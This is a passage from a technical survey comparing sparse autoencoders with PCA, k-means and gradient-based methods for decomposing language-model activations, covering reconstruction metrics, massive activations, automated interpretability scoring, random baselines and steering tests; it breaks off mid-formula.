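For a fair comparison, SAEs and SVD have to reconstruct activations from the same model, layer and tokens. Even a small share of the tokens can change the result greatly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested a published SAE for Qwen3-8B that was trained without tokens with extremely large activations. On all tokens, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 1.02, slightly worse than guessing the average activation every time. Without the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, its FVU was 0.24.

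Centring also has to match, because the same error can look much smaller when it is divided by the mean squared length of the activations instead of their variance. In the earlier example, with variances 4 and 1 and an average of (0, 10), a squared error of 1 is 20% of the total variance of 5 but less than 1% of the mean squared length of 105.

A fair comparison should include both the number of components and the number active per token (L0), because reconstruction error falls as either grows. These counts should leave out dead latents and include any extra numbers a method stores. A single score for each method is weak evidence of which reconstructs better if the settings differ. A better comparison plots error against L0 for several SAEs and shows where the other method falls on the same plot.

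*SAEBench* sets a good standard for training data by training all its SAEs on identical data in the same order. Its team cautions that even these SAEs are not directly comparable with Gemma Scope's, which had different data, more training and a different context length. The number of passes over the data is harder to equalise. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on about 82 million activations drawn from a store of 5 million, or roughly 16 passes, but fitted PCA to 1 million activations in a single pass. A second pass over the same data gives PCA exactly the same components, so the SAEs' extra passes aren't unfair in themselves, but they make it important to check the SAEs on activations they didn't train on.

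### Fixed and adaptive PCA

"PCA with 64 components" can mean fixed PCA, which uses the same top 64 directions for every token, or adaptive PCA, which picks the best 64 of all d directions for each token. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients left out, so the best 64 are those whose coefficients have the largest absolute values.

Suppose the activations of four tokens have the coefficients (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) on two principal components, and the budget is one coefficient per token. Fixed PCA keeps only the first component, so it loses the last two activations entirely and its FVU is 8/26, or 31%. Adaptive PCA uses the first component for the first two tokens and the second component for the last two, so its error is zero.

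Like adaptive PCA but unlike fixed PCA, an SAE chooses its components separately for each token. In effect, adaptive PCA is a TopK SAE with signed coefficients and a dictionary of d perpendicular directions. If an SAE beats fixed PCA at the same number of coefficients, some of the advantage may come from this freedom to choose rather than from better directions. The Eckart–Young theorem doesn't rule out this advantage, because it covers dictionaries with k components in total, not k per token.

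*SAEBench* fits its PCA baseline to 200 million activations and treats every principal component as a latent, with no limit on how many are active. Reconstruction is therefore perfect, and L0 is about equal to the activation dimension d, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs in the benchmark mostly have an L0 between 20 and 1,000, and up to 65,000 latents. The PCA baseline is useful for the benchmark's other tests, but it gives almost no evidence about whether PCA or an SAE reconstructs better from a few components.

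### The cost of naming the active components

With fixed PCA, a list of 64 numbers is enough to rebuild an activation, because everyone knows which directions they belong to. Adaptive PCA and SAEs also have to record which components are active. Choosing K components from N takes

log₂(N choose K) bits

With d = 4,096 and K = 64, this is about 471 bits for a dictionary of d components and 600 bits for one of 4d. Each fourfold increase in dictionary size adds about two bits per active component. PCA coefficients also need a sign, which adds 64 bits for adaptive PCA and narrows the gap between the two to about 65 bits.

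These costs are large relative to the coefficients themselves. If each coefficient's size takes 8 bits, the SAE needs 512 + 600 = 1,112 bits per activation. Fixed PCA needs only 9 bits per component, including the sign, and could afford 123 components for the same total. Matching L0 alone therefore favours the SAE over fixed PCA, and favours it slightly over adaptive PCA. (The dictionary itself also takes space, four times as much for 4d components, but that cost is shared by all the tokens.)

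K-means is at the other extreme. With 16,384 clusters, it describes an activation with a single cluster number, which takes 14 bits.

### K-means on Pythia-70M

Those 14 bits seemed to give surprisingly good reconstruction in an informal test on Pythia-70M. The researcher who ran it had taken SAEs' high scores as good evidence that activations are sparse sums of features, and wanted to know whether ordinary clustering could do as well. The test grouped 100,000 or 1 million activations from two layers into about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, to match the number of latents in published SAEs.

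The first version reported that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match it. A second researcher tried to reproduce this and got about 60%, then 72% after switching to the first researcher's formula. The comparison had mixed two definitions of explained variance. The k-means score was based on total error divided by total variance, whereas the published SAE scores were based on the average of a ratio calculated for each token.

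The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose one token is far from the mean, with a squared distance of 100 and a squared error of 1, and another is close to it, with a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Dividing the total error by the total distance gives 1.5/101, or 1.5% unexplained. Averaging the two tokens' ratios, 1% and 50%, gives 25.5%. Across a set of SAEs, the results of the two formulas were roughly proportional, though by a different factor in each layer, so either one will usually rank SAEs in the same order. The problem came from using one formula for k-means and the other for SAEs. The first version also didn't subtract the mean, but that mattered much less.

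When the same formula was used for both methods, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones, which often exceeded 90%. The researcher withdrew the original conclusion and now treats the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. In a quick check on GPT-2, the second researcher found that 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents. It is unclear whether k-means had more passes over its data than the SAEs did.

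Even the corrected figures look too good for 14 bits. The first researcher tentatively got 70% to 85% on random Gaussian data as well, but with code that nobody had checked. If this data had equal variance in all 512 directions, the result would be impossible. Rate–distortion theory, which limits how well a given number of bits can describe data, allows 16,384 clusters to explain at most

1 − 2^(−2 × 14/512) = 3.7%

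of the variance in new samples. So either the code was wrong or the random data, like real activations, had most of its variance in very few directions.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions. Early feed-forward blocks produce them, and they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 300 in some entry and the rest have zero. The variance of that entry is 0.01 × 0.99 × 300² = 891. If all the other entries have a total variance of 27, this entry accounts for 97% of the total variance. K-means could explain that 97% with two clusters, one for the tokens with massive activations and one for the rest.

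Delisle and Tan measured this in ten models, usually at the middle layer. PC1 held between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They then split the error of their SAEs, which had 4d latents and 64 active per token, into the part along PC1 and the part outside it. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU = w₁ × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU outside PC1

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

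FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

For GPT-2, w₁ was 0.9685 and the SAE's ordinary FVU was 0.0044. Dividing the FVU by 1 − w₁, or 0.0315, gives 0.14. The SAE therefore missed about 14% of the variance outside one direction, although it missed less than half a percent of the total variance. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on all the models where it was tested.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
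|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The Qwen SAE has the best ordinary reconstruction score in this table and the Gemma SAE has the worst, but outside PC1 the Qwen SAE scores worst.

This probably explains most of k-means's success on Pythia-70M. Its best result left 13% of the variance unexplained. If PC1 held 82% of the variance there too, and k-means rebuilt it perfectly, the correction gives 0.13/0.18, so k-means missed about 72% of the variance outside PC1. Delisle and Tan's SAE missed 11%. This is a rough estimate because the text and dictionary sizes were different, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

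The GPT-2 check is harder to interpret. Delisle and Tan also trained a GPT-2 SAE with the same settings as in the check, 3,072 latents with 32 active. It explained 99.2% of the total variance and 82% of the variance outside PC1, and neither figure is close to the check's 95%. The choice of layer, tokens or formula therefore seems to matter more than the eight-point difference between k-means and the SAE.

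Leaving out the first token of each text reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the share stays at 99.7%, because massive activations also occur at other tokens. The share can also depend on special tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, PC1 holds 77% of the variance when the software adds its usual beginning-of-text token and 9% when it doesn't.

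PC1 matters for prediction. Replacing its coefficient with the overall average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. Replacing it with the average for the same token position left GPT-2's loss at 3.93 and Llama's unchanged, so in those models nearly all the variance that dominates the score reflects little more than a token's position in the text. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, so its PC1 carries more than positional information.

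### Unstable latents and a remedy

Massive activations also make part of the SAE dictionary less reproducible, beyond the usual differences between training runs. Two latents at 60 degrees on opposite sides of PC1, each with coefficient 300, add up to 300 along PC1 because their sideways parts cancel. A single latent along PC1 with coefficient 300 would give the same result. TopK doesn't penalize using two latents instead of one if both fit within the budget, and the sideways parts can point in any direction perpendicular to PC1, so different runs learn different sets of latents.

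Removing one latent of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which causes an error of about 260. Such latents therefore look extremely important in any test that removes latents one at a time. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. Only 5.5% of the top 50 had a match in another run, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. The same pattern appeared in every model they tested where PC1 held at least 93% of the variance, but not in the two Gemma models.

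The L1 penalty distinguishes the two solutions because the pair's coefficients add up to 600 and the single latent's to 300. Adding a mild L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of matched latents in GPT-2's top 50 from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and error by less than 1%.

Their main remedy is to subtract PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add PC1 back after reconstruction. The share of the top 50 latents that matched rose to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen. The share for the whole dictionary changed much less, staying between 44% and 68%. Error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. If the SAE is already trained, removing latents that partly align with PC1 from the importance ranking makes the top 50 about as reproducible.

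This remedy must also be adjusted to make the comparison fair, because it stores a PC1 coefficient in addition to the 64 latents. Delisle and Tan repeated the test with 63 latents plus PC1. The improvement was 99% as large as before for Qwen and 68% to 80% as large for three other models.

### PCA and SAEs with 64 coefficients

With PC1 set aside, a comparison between PCA and SAEs becomes informative. Delisle and Tan gave fixed and adaptive PCA 64 coefficients each outside PC1. These are the resulting values of FVU outside PC1, with the last column for SAEs trained after removing PC1:

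| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | SAE without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The SAE gave the best reconstruction in all nine models tested. In GPT-2, choosing components separately for each token accounts for a little under half of the SAE's advantage over fixed PCA, and the rest comes from having a different dictionary. In Llama, per-token choice accounts for only about a quarter of the advantage.

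This comparison favours PCA in one respect, because PC1 doesn't count towards its 64 coefficients, whereas the ordinary SAE has to use some of its 64 active latents to represent it. On massive tokens in GPT-2, about 63 of those latents represent directions partly aligned with PC1. The comparison also favours the SAE, because the test activations came from its training data. That seems to matter little, since the error on new text was also 0.14 for GPT-2 and was 0.26 for Llama.

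The SAE's larger dictionary is a more serious concern. The SAE has 3,072 latents, while GPT-2 has 768 principal components, or 1,536 if we count the positive and negative ends of each separately. But in a separate set of runs, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 1,536 latents. These had an error of 0.18, compared with 0.15 for the full-sized SAEs in the same runs and 0.36 for adaptive PCA. Dictionary size therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

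Fixed PCA still has a higher error than the SAE after accounting for the information needed to name components. In Llama, by the earlier calculation, fixed PCA can use 123 components. The first 64 explain 31% of the variance outside PC1, and each later component explains no more than the average of those. The extra 59 can therefore add at most 28%, which leaves an error of at least 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the SAE.

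SAEs thus reconstruct these activations better than PCA for a given number of coefficients, even after the obvious corrections. But they leave 11% to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, much more than you would expect from their usual scores.

### Whitening

Whitening is a more drastic way to stop a few directions from dominating. It rotates activations onto their principal components and divides each coefficient by its standard deviation, so every direction has variance 1. PCA can then no longer rank directions by variance, but an SAE can still be used to look for sparse structure.

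Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening, and undid the whitening before measuring the error. Whitening lowered explained variance from 0.81 to 0.77 for ReLU and from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK. But it raised average accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both designs when they used the single best latent for each of 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language.

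Scores on two other tests, which remove latents to see whether they isolate a concept, improved a lot for ReLU autoencoders but did not change significantly for TopK ones, so the gain in classification is more dependable. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the higher error may come from using latents for directions that contain only noise, since whitening gives all directions equal weight.

Total error can be misleading, as Delisle and Tan found when they tested whitening on Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening made the FVU 2.4 times as high but reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%. When they ran the model on the reconstructed activations, its loss was lower with whitening (2.46) than without (2.50), despite the higher FVU. In GPT-2, whitening slightly reduced the error outside PC1 but made the model's predictions worse, so error outside PC1 isn't a perfect guide to the effect on the model either.

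### Why gradient methods need another score

By the Eckart–Young theorem, PCA gives the best reconstruction of activations for a given rank, and SVD of gradients does the same for gradients. Neither result shows which components are more useful.

In the earlier example with directions a, b and c, activations varied most along a, but b had the largest typical effect on the next layer. If the three vary independently, keeping only a explains 99% of the variance in the activations but only 1% of the variance the three directions cause in the next layer. For b, the two percentages are reversed. The J-space is a real example of this, as it holds at most a tenth of the activation variance but has a large effect on the model's answers.

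Gradient clustering and SVD of parameter gradients don't reconstruct activations at all, so neither has an FVU that we could compare with an SAE's.

For directions in activation space, a more suitable test is to replace each activation with its reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises. *SAEBench* includes this as "loss recovered", which is 1 if the loss doesn't change and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activation to zero. Because zeroing an activation raises the loss so much, this score can make a method look better than it is. If the original loss is 3 and zeroing raises it to 11, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.4 scores 0.95, although a rise of 0.4 is substantial. The rise in loss is easier to interpret than the score.

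Most models rescale activations to a standard length before using them, which makes gradients small at tokens with massive activations. SVD of gradients may therefore rank the first principal component (PC1) low even in Qwen, where removing it more than triples the loss. A reconstruction from the top gradient directions could then fail just because it leaves out PC1, even if its other directions are good. Including PC1 in every method's reconstruction, and counting it toward every method's budget, avoids this problem.

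## Which components are easier to interpret, and do they beat random baselines?

A dictionary can rebuild activations accurately even if nobody can say what any of its components mean. Checking a component by hand means reading dozens of texts, which isn't practical for an SAE with a million latents. Most comparisons therefore use automated interpretability, in which one language model describes each component and a second model tests the description.

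### How automated scoring works

OpenAI researchers introduced this scoring method for single neurons in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They ran the language model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and recorded a component's coefficient on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest coefficients, and it wrote a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". They then gave GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, half with high coefficients and half chosen at random, and it predicted the coefficient on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true coefficients, so a useless description scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

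This version, known as simulation, takes a lot of computation because the model guesses a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions that cost at most about a fifth as much. In detection scoring, a model reads the description and a passage and judges whether the component is active anywhere in the passage. The usual detection test works in the opposite direction, using the component's coefficient to predict whether a known concept is present. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the component.

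Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree. Suppose a latent responds to "the" only in legal text, and its description is just "the word 'the'". Fuzzing gives a high score because the marked tokens fit the description. Detection gives a low score because "the" also occurs in most passages where the latent is inactive. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions against the text. These ratings correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69, simulation scores at 0.60 and detection scores at 0.59.

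In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied latents from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They had another Claude model rate how well the text that activated a latent matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). This method can't detect text that fits the description but doesn't activate the latent, so a latent described as "starts with L" could score 3 even if "lion" didn't activate it.

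### Why the scores favour sparse components

Detection scoring needs passages where the component is active and passages where it isn't. These are easy to tell apart for an SAE latent, because its coefficient is zero on most text. A principal component's coefficient is almost never exactly zero, so the tester has to choose a cut-off, and the score depends on that choice.

Simulation doesn't need a cut-off, but it also favours sparse components. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, where its coefficient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a description picks out exactly those tokens but doesn't predict how strong each coefficient is, its guesses have a correlation of 0.96 with the true values. For a principal component whose coefficients follow a bell curve, a description that picks out exactly the top 1% of tokens gives a correlation of only 0.27, because the coefficient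 also varies across the other 99%.

This advantage is partly fair, since a component that is simply on or off is easier to describe and use. But it means that the score measures sparsity as well as meaning. Paulo and colleagues found that keeping only the most active neurons on each token made neurons more interpretable. These sparser neurons still scored well below SAE latents, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the SAEs' lead over neurons.

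Using only the texts with the highest coefficients makes both kinds of component look more interpretable than they are. When Paulo and colleagues wrote descriptions from the top examples alone, the descriptions were concise and good at rejecting inactive text, but they missed many weaker activations. A test that also used only top examples would not have revealed this. The problem could be worse for PCA. In the earlier case of two features 60 degrees apart, PC1's highest coefficients occur where both features are strong, so the top examples look consistent, but a middling coefficient could come from either feature.

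### The first comparison with PCA

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs on Pythia-70M with PCA, independent component analysis (ICA), random directions and single entries of the residual stream. ICA looks for directions whose coefficients are as statistically independent as possible. The researchers scored 150 components of each kind at each layer.

SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. ICA, the best alternative, caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE was barely ahead of the others. Even in layer 1 the scores varied widely, and the first five latents in the dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be harder to describe from the text that activates them, because their role is to influence the next word.

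Dictionary size was not the main reason for the SAEs' lead, since SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. When Cunningham and colleagues tested descriptions only on random fragments, all the scores fell, but SAEs kept their lead, especially in early layers. They argue that this version of the test underestimates SAEs, because a rare latent may hardly activate in a small random sample. But dense components are also at a disadvantage on random text, as the bell-curve example shows, so neither version of the test is neutral.

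This was good early evidence that SAE latents are easier to describe than principal components, at least in the early layers of a very small model. However, each component got only one description, based on its highest coefficients, so the descriptions didn't cover the negative end of the principal components.

### How much of a score is noise

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much interpretability scores depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. They varied the text dataset, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. On Pythia-160M, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring latents on one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring on another.

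Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Detection was the most stable scoring method overall. Fuzzing scores for individual latents changed considerably even when only the wording of the description changed, but fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' test, so there is a case for reporting both scores.

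Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran *SAEBench*'s interpretability test five times on the same Gemma 2 2B SAE. The mean score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. This looks much better than van der Ben and colleagues' result, but Chanin repeated one procedure and averaged over many latents. Small differences between SAEs are therefore weak evidence, and a ranking of individual latents from one run is weaker still. A large average gap between SAEs and PCA could easily exceed this noise.

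Chanin also found that *SAEBench*'s test of removing misleading cues is noisy and sometimes gives lower scores as an SAE trains longer. This may be why Zhu and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues got opposite results for signed SAEs on that test.

Another response is to score latents without describing them. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes two ways to do this, so that the score reflects the latents and not how well a model describes them.

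### Recovery of known features

A stable score could still measure the wrong thing. One check is to build activations from made-up features and see whether an SAE finds those features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features. Each activation contained about 20 features, and the SAEs' number of latents and sparsity matched the data.

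When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of activations) and Matryoshka (which trains nested groups of latents) recovered almost none of them. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

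Most of the recovered features were the most common ones, so these percentages understate how much of the data the SAEs captured. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. But researchers may most want to find the rare features, and they could not tell from the reconstruction score that these were missing.

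The test may also be harder than the problem SAEs face in a large model, because the activations had few dimensions for the number of features they represented. Sparse recovery generally needs a width several times larger than K·log(k/K), which is about 101 here, and the activations had only 100 dimensions. At the realistic sizes considered earlier, the width was about ten times K·log(k/K). Recovery was still possible, since TopK solved the version with equally common features. Korznikov and colleagues got the same ranking on another synthetic dataset with correlated and hierarchical features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

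### Random directions on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by preventing SAEs from learning some of their directions. One baseline froze the writing directions at their random starting values throughout training, and another did the same with the reading directions. The third let each writing direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

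These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Writing directions stay near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random writing directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random reading directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

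The third column measures how well a single latent can classify text by properties such as language or profession, where guessing would score 0.50. The last column measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

To test interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each SAE and use the descriptions to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose writing directions stayed near random. They conclude that good scores on current tests don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

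However, the baselines are only partly random, because training can move each latent a long way towards a feature. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced single-latent accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.64, but this still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a perpendicular feature.

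An interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which depends on its reading direction. Both baselines with constrained writing directions still had trained reading directions, so the first and second rows differ less in what they test about interpretability than their names suggest. Random reading directions are a stricter test, and they did much worse, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7. That is still notable for untrained directions. A possible reason is that a high threshold leaves only the few kinds of text that lie furthest along a random direction, and these may have something in common.

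No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The paper's main figures use the best baseline for each test, which was the SAE with random writing directions for classification and the one with nearly random writing directions for editing. Over three training runs in each setting, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent classification and 20 of 30 on editing.

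Testing one latent at a time may be unfair to SAEs, since they may represent a concept with a group of latents. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the gap between trained SAEs and the best baseline was still only 3% to 8% when classifiers used five latents. These gaps look larger when expressed as error rates. At layer 19 of the same model, accuracy was 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.83 for the best baseline, so the baseline made about 70% more mistakes.

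### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another check is to randomise the language model and train the SAE as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing.

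The scores were similar in many settings, particularly for the largest model, but the trained versions of the smallest models did noticeably better. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated. The scores in this control were close to chance.

SAEs trained on random transformers may score well because even a model with random weights starts from the same vector whenever it sees the same token, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents came to represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models.

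Defenders of SAEs made much the same point in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter argued that latents for single tokens are the easiest to score, because "active on this word" is a simple description to test. The same commenter had found a latent that tracked a token's position, and wouldn't expect to see one in a random model. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE trained on that model had many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file", but the researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for the others.

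These are good reasons to think that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. But they don't justify the scores, and another commenter in the thread blamed the evaluation method for the result. The replies also predate Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, which need a separate answer because they used a trained language model.

The same problem could affect comparisons with PCA. A large SAE has room for thousands of latents that each respond to one common word, whereas PCA has only d directions. These easy cases could account for some of the SAE's lead in average score, so a comparison should report them separately.

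### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

Random baselines show how well a method could do without learning much. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) instead built a very good dictionary for one task and checked how close SAEs came to it. In the task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which attention heads produce this answer.

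Three properties determine the answer: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first. For each possible value of each property, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations of the prompts that had it and subtracted the overall average. The activation for the example is then approximately

average + u(single name is Mary) + u(repeated name is John) + u(Mary comes first)

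This has the same form as an SAE reconstruction with three active components, except that the researchers know what each component means. It gives a more realistic target than a perfect score on an automated test, which might be unattainable.

When Makelov and colleagues replaced the heads' activations with reconstructions, basic ReLU SAEs preserved the model's performance well if they were trained on prompts from this task, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. In a harder test, the researchers edited one property by removing one component and adding another, then checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. They also considered the size of the edit, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by replacing the entire activation. Basic SAEs did much worse on this test than the supervised dictionary, but TopK and another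 newer design came close to it.

They also repeated the editing test with random writing directions, and this SAE did significantly worse. That agrees with the table above, where random writing directions reduced the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55. Sufficiently specific tests can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one.

To measure interpretability, Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts that activated a latent with the prompts that had a given property. Suppose a latent is active on 100 prompts, including 80 of the 90 whose answer is Mary. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.89, and the F1 score that combines them is 0.84. Many SAE latents scored above 0.8 for some property or combination of properties. The supervised components score 1 by construction.

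This test doesn't require a model to write descriptions, and it would also work for principal components if a cut-off were set at each end. However, someone has to know the relevant properties in advance, which is feasible for a fixed sentence pattern but much harder for ordinary text.

### Gradient-derived components

There is little comparable evidence for gradient methods. None of these comparisons includes SVD or clustering of gradients, or SVD of a Jacobian. Michaud and colleagues inspected their gradient clusters by eye, and Rosser's scores don't test whether anyone can describe a component. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses fuzzing to score SAE latents, not the Jacobian's singular vectors. Its SAEs decompose the activations at the input and output of a feed-forward block, and they are trained with a penalty that makes the Jacobian between their latents sparse.

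Scoring gradient components would also need a different procedure. A loss gradient depends on the next token, so the input to the model writing the description would have to include it. The tester would also have to choose whether to rank texts by how much of the component their activations contain or by how sensitive the loss is to it, and the two rankings could produce different descriptions of the same component.

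Descriptions of the input may not suit these components. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases, they generated text with and without the latent's influence, then measured how much more plausible a description of that influence became when a model was given the altered text. Latents from a trained SAE did better on this test than latents from a random one, especially when the intervention was strong. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better than those with high ones. Gradient methods choose directions for their effect on the output, so this test would probably be fairer to them than fuzzing.

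## Which components change the model's behaviour when moved?

Only an intervention can test whether a component can control the model's behaviour. Accurate reconstruction or a clear description doesn't guarantee it. Moving the model's activations far enough in any direction changes the output, often into nonsense, so a useful test measures whether the intervention produces the intended change with little damage to other behaviour.

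Drechsel and Herbold ran a test like this on ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks covered concepts such as gender, religion, the country a city is in, and which of two names should come next. They combined three signals (activations, activation gradients and parameter gradients) with two estimators, which are ways of turning many examples into one direction. Earlier methods differed in both signal and estimator, so nobody could tell which difference mattered.

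### From pairs of words to a direction

Each example is a text that stops just before a word, together with the actual word and an alternative, such as "he" and "she". Let F be the signal for the actual word and A the signal for the alternative. The first estimator, the contrastive mean, averages the differences over N examples:

d = (1/N) Σ oᵢ(Fᵢ − Aᵢ)

The sign oᵢ is 1 or −1, chosen so that "he" and "she" examples don't cancel. Applying this to activations gives contrastive activation addition, which was a baseline for Power Steering.

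The contrastive mean of activation gradients has a simple interpretation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the word's probability, so for an example with "he"

F − A = −∇ log p(he) + ∇ log p(she) = −∇ log(p(he)/p(she))

Apart from its sign, d is therefore the direction in which a small step most increases the average log-odds of "he" over "she". Interventions based on parameter gradients edit the weights instead of the activations.

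The second estimator is a small network with a single latent. It takes a signal S as input, computes z = tanh(w·S + b), and uses z to predict the difference F − A. Its structure resembles one latent of an SAE, but it learns to predict differences specified in advance rather than to reconstruct activations.

Neither estimator is an SVD, and a mean can point in a different direction from the first singular vector. Suppose two examples give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their mean is (1, 0), because the second entries cancel. If the differences are the rows of a matrix, its first right singular vector is (0, 1), because the squared entries add up to 8 in the second column and 2 in the first. A good result for averaged gradients is therefore not evidence that the singular vectors of gradients would do well.

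### The two scores

For detection, the contrastive mean uses the cosine similarity between d and an example's signal. Drechsel and Herbold calculate four numbers from these similarities and use the lowest as the component's score. Two are AUCs, each the chance that a random example of the concept scores above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. One AUC compares the concept with neutral text, and the other with the hardest rival concept, such as another religion. The remaining two numbers are the shares of neutral and rival examples that a fixed threshold correctly rejects.

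The intervention score is

(ΔP⁺ + ΔP⁻)/2

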